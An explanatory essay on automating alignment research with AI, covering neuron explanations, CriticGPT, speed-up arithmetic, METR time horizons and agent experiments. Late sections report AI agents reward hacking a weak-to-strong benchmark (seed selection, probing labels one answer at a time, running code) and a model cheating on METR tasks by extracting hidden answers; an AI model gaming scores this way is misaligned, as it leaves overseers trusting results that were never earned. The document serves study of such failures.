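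Cammarata puts the difference down to weak tools and older network designs. One neuron in a modern model responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have several unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it only looked at the preceding text. Other neurons have functions that seem unrelated but developed from one another. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

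He calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The figure is also for Qwen, not GPT-2. If newer designs produce cleaner neurons, as he believes, GPT-2's may have been messy after all. In that case, GPT-4 had a harder task than a model explaining Qwen's neurons would have today.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that make it fire looks like nonsense, and an automated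 description based on such texts did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

OpenAI had listed this limitation in 2023, using the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. GPT-4 saw only the text that activated the neuron, so it could describe what made the neuron fire but couldn't tell which function the neuron served.

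A newer version of the task shows how much the procedure mattered. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, instead of reading five excerpts and answering once. Given such a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text seldom contains near misses like "Thursday", so this test may miss the same errors as the 2023 score. The researchers also ran a better test, in which they switched a neuron off and filled in activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The 73% applies only to strong activations, but the weak ones seem to matter little, since removing the weakest 92.2% in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction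 error by only 2.9%.

The dispute about neurons continues. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support the new view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the weak-activation test on 23 open models and found that larger ones need many more neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, reading 286,000 of them per token would require a great deal of automated help. inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90% figure independently.

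Of the three possible causes, the score has the strongest case against it, because the argument about "2001" is arithmetic and holds for any model and any explainer. GPT-4 was a limited explainer working with half of the relevant evidence. The audit offers slight evidence against blaming GPT-2's neurons. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by measuring which ones activated on the relevant words in the test sentences, and swapping those changed GPT-2's answers far more than swapping the ones GPT-4 had picked. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. This selection had the advantage of using the test material, and a fifth of a layer is still over a thousand neurons, but those neurons did contain information that GPT-4's explanations had missed.

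### Finding flaws in summaries, before GPT-4

A model can also help by criticising another model's work, which is a form of scalable oversight. OpenAI had tried this before GPT-4 existed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to point out flaws in summaries of short stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022).

Paid workers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the model's criticisms were on average less helpful than human-written ones.

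A worker who sees eight criticisms might accept bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had some workers write summaries containing a well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Other workers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and still only 45% of the time with help. The workers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms and 71% of the aided ones to be valid, so the help did not make people noticeably more gullible.

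### CriticGPT

Two years later, the same approach with GPT-4 produced CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked in OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Leike was the senior author. They moved from summaries to code, using real questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data. They chose code partly because an AI system doing alignment research would probably write a lot of it, and partly because code is precise, which makes it easier to settle whether a supposed bug is real.

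The researchers' main source of test cases was code written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Each contractor described the bug as though they had just caught it in review. The researchers also gave contractors access to a critic model and asked them to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code without knowing their source. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF, much as OpenAI trains ChatGPT, and kept some of the altered answers for testing. A second test set consisted of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already spotted.

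In one published example of a good critique, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would pass. CriticGPT wrote that a similarly named folder would defeat the test and named a standard function that does the check properly. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, which was very likely what the user had asked for, and warned that this "could create unintended vulnerabilities".

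The researchers compared CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT, contractors working alone, and contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and both models caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors. GPT-4 could therefore beat these reviewers without special training. CriticGPT's training still helped a good deal. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

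The gap was smaller on natural bugs, where 50% would mean no difference:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

A person had already found each of these bugs, so the set leaves out any that are too subtle for a human reviewer and probably overstates the contractors' ability. These bugs were also easier and less severe than the planted ones, which resembled CriticGPT's training data. The true result for ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes probably lies between these two.

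The contractors were also not the best available reviewers. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models. They attributed the contractors' poor results mostly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A careful alignment researcher reviewing code from their own project would have been much harder to beat.

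Models invented bugs far more often than people did. In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and made several confident objections, at least one of them to a problem that did not exist. CriticGPT produced fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but the CriticGPT paper still called the rate "quite high". Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of the bad ones, and their critiques contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's alone but more than those of unaided people. These critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mostly by removing errors.

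A critic that lists more problems will catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques, a second model scored each for quality, and the system added a bonus for every problem a critique raised, then picked the critique with the highest total. A bigger bonus gave longer lists. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant running the whole training process once for each.

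They also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers working without critiques marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may come from reviewers being swayed by a plausible critique. About three-quarters of the critiques did not lead to a much lower rating.

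The least encouraging result, reported in an appendix, comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems. One solution in each pair had passed the official tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly change how often they were right. Unlike the other experiments, this one measured whether a person with the critic's help reaches the correct verdict. The researchers suspected that the test was unfair to the critic, because it had taken many attempts to generate the passing solutions and the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

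OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it had started to bring such critics into its training process. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but they had not shown that it would produce a better model. They noted that a critic with consistent blind spots could make the data worse. They tested short answers and did not study multi-file projects or bugs that arise from the interaction of many lines, both of which are common in research code.

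### Small tasks with an answer on file

Each neuron and each piece of code was a separate task that fit in one prompt, and failing on one did not affect the next, whereas a bad early decision in a research project can undermine later work. GPT-4 could fail on most neurons and still give OpenAI a thousand explanations worth examining further.

Telling good work from bad also took little effort, because each job came with something to compare GPT-4's output against. For the neurons, this was a record of the real activations, and for the code, it was usually a description of the planted bug. That description was essential. Contractors agreed fairly well about whether a critique mentioned a known bug, but much less about which of two critiques was better overall. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without any planted bugs, the critics did badly even on naturally occurring bugs.

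However, the comparison has to be thorough. OpenAI had the real activations for every neuron but still gave high scores to explanations that were wrong about a third of the time, because it checked them on only ten excerpts. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which experiment to drop, have no known answer to compare against.

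## How capable a research assistant would have to be

GPT-4 could explain some neurons and find a fair number of bugs, but people did the rest of the research. How much more capable an assistant must be depends on what people want from it. Some want a system that could take over all of alignment research, and others would settle for one that helps as much as a good colleague would.

### As good as the best researchers

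Leike's plan calls only for an AI that matches people in the fields that matter for alignment research. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), he, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu argued that such "narrower" systems would be enough, and they expected them to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or ones much smarter than humans. They also thought language models suited the job, because researchers can phrase many of their tasks as text or code, which a model can work on without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI's models of 2022 weren't yet good enough.

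A year later, Leike described the target to Wiblin as a system "roughly as smart as the smartest alignment researchers". That is a high bar, though lower than superintelligence, and his plan of aligning one model at a time requires nothing smarter.

Carlsmith also sets the level at top human experts or above, and applies it to every cognitive task in alignment research. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people do all the research themselves, and in the second, they first build an aligned expert-level system and then continue with its help. If people could succeed alone, he argues, they could also align a weaker system, and its help would not stop them from finishing. So the second route works whenever the first does, and it may work even when people alone would fail.

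This is a good reason to aim for expert-level AI first, but it doesn't show that expert level is enough. Carlsmith accepts that people might run out of time, or that the problem might be too hard for any amount of expert-level research to solve. He also distinguishes reaching this level from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the quality or safety of the research, so people might still have to supervise an expert-level system.

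In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike added trust to his requirements. He wants a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do the work well. A very capable model with bad intentions would be good enough at the research, but the team could not trust it to do the work well.

At each of these levels, AI could do the whole job. The threshold for usefulness may be much lower, because a model can speed up research substantially while people still do much of it.

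### Small tasks and the whole picture

One small task Leike described to Filan was reading a paper the team had just written and suggesting new experiments. The model would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens, so it would not need long-run goals. A general recipe could then combine many such tasks, such as writing code, describing the results and suggesting what to do next. Auto-GPT, a popular 2023 program, worked roughly like this by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts.

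These tasks are short but difficult. Leike asked Filan to imagine putting such questions to an "A-star researcher", and people that good at suggesting experiments are rare in any field. Combining tasks also requires reliability. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

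Filan objected that a model cannot decide what to do next from the results alone. It has to know which project would do most to solve superalignment in four years, and he thought that working out what an aligned AI requires was a significant part of what makes alignment research hard. Leike agreed that the model needs the broader goals, but said people could put them in the prompt. He said training would not have to reward the model for how a project turned out years later. Instead, a person could judge each suggestion straight away by asking whether it looked better than any direction they could have thought of. He pointed to OpenAI's work on mathematics, where feedback on every step of a solution had taught a model more effectively than feedback on the final answer.

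Leike conceded that a model trained on whole projects from start to finish might be more capable, but he was willing to give up some ability for a system he could trust. A chatbot that is safer but noticeably worse loses customers, whereas an automated researcher only has to be useful to the team that runs it, whose alternative is to hire more people.

His reply addresses the model's motives better than its ability. A model can know about a four-year goal without being trained to pursue one. But it still has to understand the field well enough to choose a good experiment, and the person judging it has to recognise when an idea is better than their own. Leike himself told Filan that experts disagree a lot about which directions are promising.

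More recent agents have done well with short sessions when software scores their attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents spend up to 48 hours looking for training methods that reduce known failures such as deception. Each attempt was a new session, with a file recording what the agent had already tried. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is evidence against Filan's objection for this kind of problem. But people had already made the biggest decisions, which were what failures to work on and which benchmarks to measure them by.

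### The arithmetic of 99%

Leike told Filan that to get a lot of work out of the system, his team would want to automate "99 or 99.9% of the tasks". It would then have 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research output. To see where such numbers come from, let *p* be the share of the work, measured in the hours people now spend on it, that no longer takes any human time. A project that used to take 1,000 hours now takes 1,000 × (1 − *p*), so the same people can finish more projects by a factor of

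speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

This gives 10 times the output when 90% of the work is automated, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. The last tasks matter most because automating the first 500 of 1,000 hours of work only doubles output, while automating nine of the last ten hours multiplies it by ten.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies a more general version to science. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *S* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster. A contributor to *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* wrote that "a chain can’t be as strong as its strongest link", meaning that being very good at some tasks can't make up for being slow at the rest.

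Leike's figures treat the automated work as free. In practice somebody has to explain the task, read the result and fix what is wrong. Suppose this takes a fraction *c* of the time the work used to take. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *pc*)

which is Duraisamy's formula with *S* = 1/*c*. At *c* = 0.2, each hour of work handed to the model costs a person 12 minutes.

| Share of work automated | No checking | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 |
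|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Even if the model does all the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 5 when *c* is 0.2. A team can therefore gain more from faster checking than from further automation. With *c* at 0.2 and 90% of the work automated, halving the checking time raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3, while automating the remaining 10% raises it only to 5.

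A thousandfold gain would leave people at most 3.6 seconds to check each hour's worth of work, even if the model did all of it. Nobody can review research in that time, so Leike's largest figure depends on a model that people can mostly leave unchecked. His later condition about trust would make this possible. Teams could also check a sample. If they examine one piece of work in ten at *c* = 0.2, the average *c* falls to 0.02 and the limit rises to 50, but they never look at the other nine-tenths. Whether that is safe depends on how well checking works.

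Checking the assistant's work can also take more time than the assistant saves. At *c* = 1 the assistant makes no difference, and above that it slows people down. In METR's first trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI, which is what the formula gives if they handed over everything at *c* = 1.19.

Leike told Filan that the field would already move faster if people only evaluated alignment research instead of doing it. In the formula, that means *p* = 1 and *c* is below 1. He is surely right about many papers, since reading one takes far less time than writing it. But a reader who trusts the authors to be honest and competent has not checked the work as strictly as they would need to check an untrusted model's work.

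### Usefulness by degrees

The formula has no point at which a model suddenly becomes useful. If a "substantial" speed-up means doubling output, the model has to do half the work when checking is free, or 62.5% of it when *c* is 0.2. Someone satisfied with a 30% gain would set a much lower threshold for usefulness.

We can use the same calculation to find how much work an AI must take over to produce a claimed speed-up. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Mythos. Redwood Research suggests a plain reading of this, that the company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having its technical staff work four times as many hours. To produce that gain, the AI has to save 75% of the staff's time. With *c* at 0.2, it would have to take over 94% of the work. For a gain of 1.5x, which Redwood Research finds more believable, it would have to take over 42%.

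Respondents to METR's 2026 survey of technical workers also described a gradual rise. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has reasons to think such estimates are too high, and respondents may not remember the previous year well.

The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, and it may not. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes several futures that participants had in mind. In one, AI automates more and more of the work, the gains speed up further automation, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In another, a few tasks are hard to automate and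 limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. In a third, called the "expanding pie" view, researchers keep discovering that progress needs some new contribution that AI can't yet make. If that is right, *p* falls each time the list grows.

A longer list can also be a good sign, because models can add work that wasn't worth doing before. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI had never hired people to go through a model's neurons one by one, because it had never made sense to. GPT-4's work on neurons therefore saved hardly any human hours, and the formula doesn't count the benefit of doing something new.

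Alignment research also needs more than human hours. Duraisamy's main point about science is that AI mostly speeds up thinking, while experiments still need equipment and time. Alignment researchers need computing power and have to wait while models train. More copies of an AI researcher may not help much either, because copies of one model may well keep having the same idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, so extra researchers speed things up only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks.

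### Why experiments come first

Suppose one alignment researcher spends 90% of her time programming and running experiments. Another, a theorist, spends 10% of his time programming and the rest on definitions and arguments. A new model can do all the programming and experiments at *c* = 0.2 but can't help with theory. It makes the first researcher 3.6 times as productive and the theorist only 9% more productive, so it is past the usefulness threshold for her but far below it for him.

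The effort of checking a model's work widens the gap. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is work where people only check whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder because they must judge whether an experiment is interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, but scientists have a good record of making such judgments. Conceptual work is the hardest to check. A person who must think through a theoretical argument from scratch to see whether it holds may save no time by having a model write it.

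Toner and colleagues list four kinds of AI research task in roughly increasing order of difficulty for AI: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They know of benchmarks for the first two but not for the others. Full automation requires all four, but a model that can do only the first two can still do a lot of empirical alignment research, as long as people supply the ideas and direction.

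Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will then help with the rest. A large amount of it could go into testing scalable oversight, for instance, or detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a hidden objective. People could use the improved methods to judge conceptual work by AI systems, so on this plan the first useful model doesn't need to be good at philosophy.

Leike's observation that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time suggests that the approach could make researchers much more productive. If those decisions took 2% of the hours, a model without taste could in principle still make the team up to 50 times as productive. But Leike (2026) also wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". Both remarks can be true, because people may spend little time choosing experiments and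 still need taste to judge the results. In that case, a model without taste leaves them with a large *c*.

Jacob Pfau went further in a reply to Leike's January essay, also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Pfau argued that all parts of research involve fuzzy judgement. A model that writes a new codebase decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. If so, a team cannot hand over 98% of the work and keep the 2% that needs judgement, because every task needs some judgement.

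Leike proposes several ways to make up for poor taste. A team could train a model on examples of good taste, or let models try many things, filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones several times. Replication would catch flukes, but it wouldn't reveal that a question was badly chosen, and filtering also takes some taste. These methods should work best where the research has a measurable goal, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents.

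### A colleague instead of a replacement

Demski thinks the automated researcher is the wrong goal. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, he accepted that OpenAI's team did not mean to remove people entirely, but he wanted them much more involved. The plan also seemed circular to him, because a team whose main approach to alignment is to speed up alignment research with AI may have no research of its own to speed up. He proposed pairing engineers with safety researchers who already had their own approach and could tell them whether a tool helped.

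Demski's brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and it replied with a sensible list of things to consider. A question would have been more useful, because he already had a specific idea and had not finished explaining it. Demski compared such models to a nervous intern in the first week of a job. He thought companies built them to deliver finished work rather than to collaborate because finished work is easier to collect as training data, and because a button that delivers a result is easier to imagine and appeals to whoever controls the budget.

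A collaborator can be less capable than an automated researcher, because a human researcher sets the direction, catches mistakes and decides whether the result is right. The collaborator also never has to complete a project alone. But it needs to be better than an autonomous system would have to be at some things, such as asking the right question, disagreeing when it should and retaining corrections. To help models retain corrections, Demski suggested a tool that would let a researcher highlight a bad passage, choose a correction and preview how it would change the model's later answers.

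A model that needs a person working alongside it can raise that person's output only so far. If the person needs half the time they would have needed alone, their output doubles, and a thousand more copies of the model will not raise it much further. Leike's plan aims for larger gains than such a model can offer. Doubling output would still be a substantial speed-up, and a researcher who is involved throughout is more likely to notice when the work goes wrong.

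Anthropic's engineers worked rather like this in 2025. They told the company that they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, and most went back and forth with it on the rest. Fully delegating 20% of their work, with no time spent checking it, would have made them only 1.25 times as productive, so any larger gain had to come from working with Claude on the rest.

### Where GPT-4 stood

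Leike told Filan that nearly all the tasks he had in mind had text as both input and output. The most complicated exception he could think of was looking at plots, which he said "even GPT-4 can do". So GPT-4 could take in the material and produce answers in the right form, but the quality of its work fell short.

GPT-4 had some ability to write code and describe data, which were among the skills Leike named. The most demanding of his small tasks was suggesting what to do next, and Demski's experience with that was discouraging. For conceptual work, *c* was probably close to or above 1.

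Suppose, generously, that GPT-4 could do a fifth of an empirical researcher's work and that explaining, checking and fixing took half the time it saved. The researcher's output would rise by 11%, which a team could easily fail to notice. Anthropic's alignment managers implied a range of gains with the same low end for the much stronger tools they had in late 2025, so even this estimate may be too high for GPT-4.

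## Experiments in which AI agents carry out alignment research

That estimate treats GPT-4 as an assistant that answers one request at a time. Researchers also ran GPT-4 as an agent, inside a program that lets it repeatedly read files, run code, look at the results and decide what to do next. An agent can in principle carry out a whole experiment, and an automated alignment researcher would have to be an agent.

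### GPT-4 as an experimenter

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning tasks for agents. Each task supplied a dataset and a problem description, and the agent had to build a model that performed well. An agent based on GPT-4 succeeded almost 90% of the time on old, well-known datasets. Its success rate fell as low as 10% on recent machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. It never succeeded on BabyLM, a research challenge to train a language model on a small amount of text.

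The old datasets and many people's solutions to them had been online for years, so GPT-4's training data probably included much of what it needed. The Kaggle contests were too recent to be in the training data, though they may also have been harder. Alignment experiments are more like the contests than the old datasets, because nobody has published the solutions.

The final version of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 13 tasks. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, 37.5%, ahead of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The paper names long-term planning and made-up information among the main obstacles.

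Progress on research that needs new methods was slow at first. *MLRC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, took seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions. The best agent, which used an experimental version of Google's Gemini, closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline solution and the top human entrants.

### From four minutes to twelve hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The measure covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026.

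To find it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. One way of writing the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

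The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work by itself, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third and is inconsistent on the rest.

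Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that compiles METR's figures, lists a time horizon of roughly four minutes for the best models of early 2024. That fits the trend reported by Kwa and colleagues, who measured a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-4 came out 23 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and halving 50 minutes every seven months over that period gives about five minutes.

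The newest figures are much less certain. The Decoder, a news site, reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR has few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent program, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated, and METR does not consider any of the resulting estimates robust.

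| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of early 2024 | about 4 minutes | Metavert |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | METR |

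An increase in time horizon from four minutes to twelve hours is a factor of 180, but equal factors don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was probably closer in ability to the late-2024 models with half-hour horizons than its own horizon suggests, and probably only a little further behind the 2026 models than they were.

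METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them. A long time horizon on these tasks makes it plausible that a model could carry out a research project, but testing this requires an experiment.

### Nine copies of Claude on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem OpenAI's researchers studied in December 2023. A weak model (the teacher) supplies error-ridden labels, and a strong model (the student) learns from them.

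The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student is 75% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

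*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student was 64.6% accurate, and 0.97 would mean it was 79.4% accurate.

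The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each had a different but vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Beyond that, they decided for themselves what to try.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, uses how the student already groups the examples internally. The teacher's label for an example is more likely to be right if most of the example's neighbours in that grouping have the same label. The method combines this signal with a few similar ones and trains the student on the best-scoring half of the examples. The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail and described this method as one of the stranger ones.

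The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, while the agents spent 800. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Finally, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and the best score from hundreds of attempts at the same test is partly luck.

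Testing the methods on other tasks removes much of that luck. The researchers tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks, where the student learned to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

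The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspected that they had asked the model for its preferences too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. A single attempt at one method can't show whether the agents' discoveries are useless for production models or whether this one needed more work.

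### Reward hacking by the agents

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the student did not need the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to score well, or worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and they kept finding new ones after patching the old ones.

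Wen and colleagues also tried limiting how often agents could submit. This suppressed the cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents kept cheating but used their submissions more carefully. The researchers concluded that anyone using such agents should test the results on entirely new datasets.

### How much direction the agents needed

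The agents given different starting points reached a PGR four times the human one, while nine agents without them reached almost three times. Those nine soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly having the student train on its own labels. More detailed instructions made the results worse. Agents told to follow a fixed sequence of steps did less well than agents that organised their own work and often ran a small test of an idea before committing to it. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many that sounded sensible failed in practice.

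Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoTrainess* that human know-how can help agents. They gave GPT-5.4 tools and rules for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. Its score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 on a benchmark where agents have ten hours to turn a raw language model into a useful one. In tests on one of the raw models, removing the training tools hurt performance most, so the gain may have come mainly from reliable tools. That does not conflict with the finding that agents plan better when left alone. Even with the help, GPT-5.4 scored far below the 51.1 achieved by the developers' own finished versions of the same models.

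### Ten alignment failures in small models

Weak-to-strong supervision is only one problem, and progress on it is unusually easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten failures: agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, complying with jailbreaks, following instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, deceiving, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

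Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read other agents' survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or have a stronger model write the training examples, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

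closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

This is the same idea as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed a quarter of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' target was the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* results. If a method closes 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.43 but the geometric mean is 0.32. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents could not score well by specialising. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

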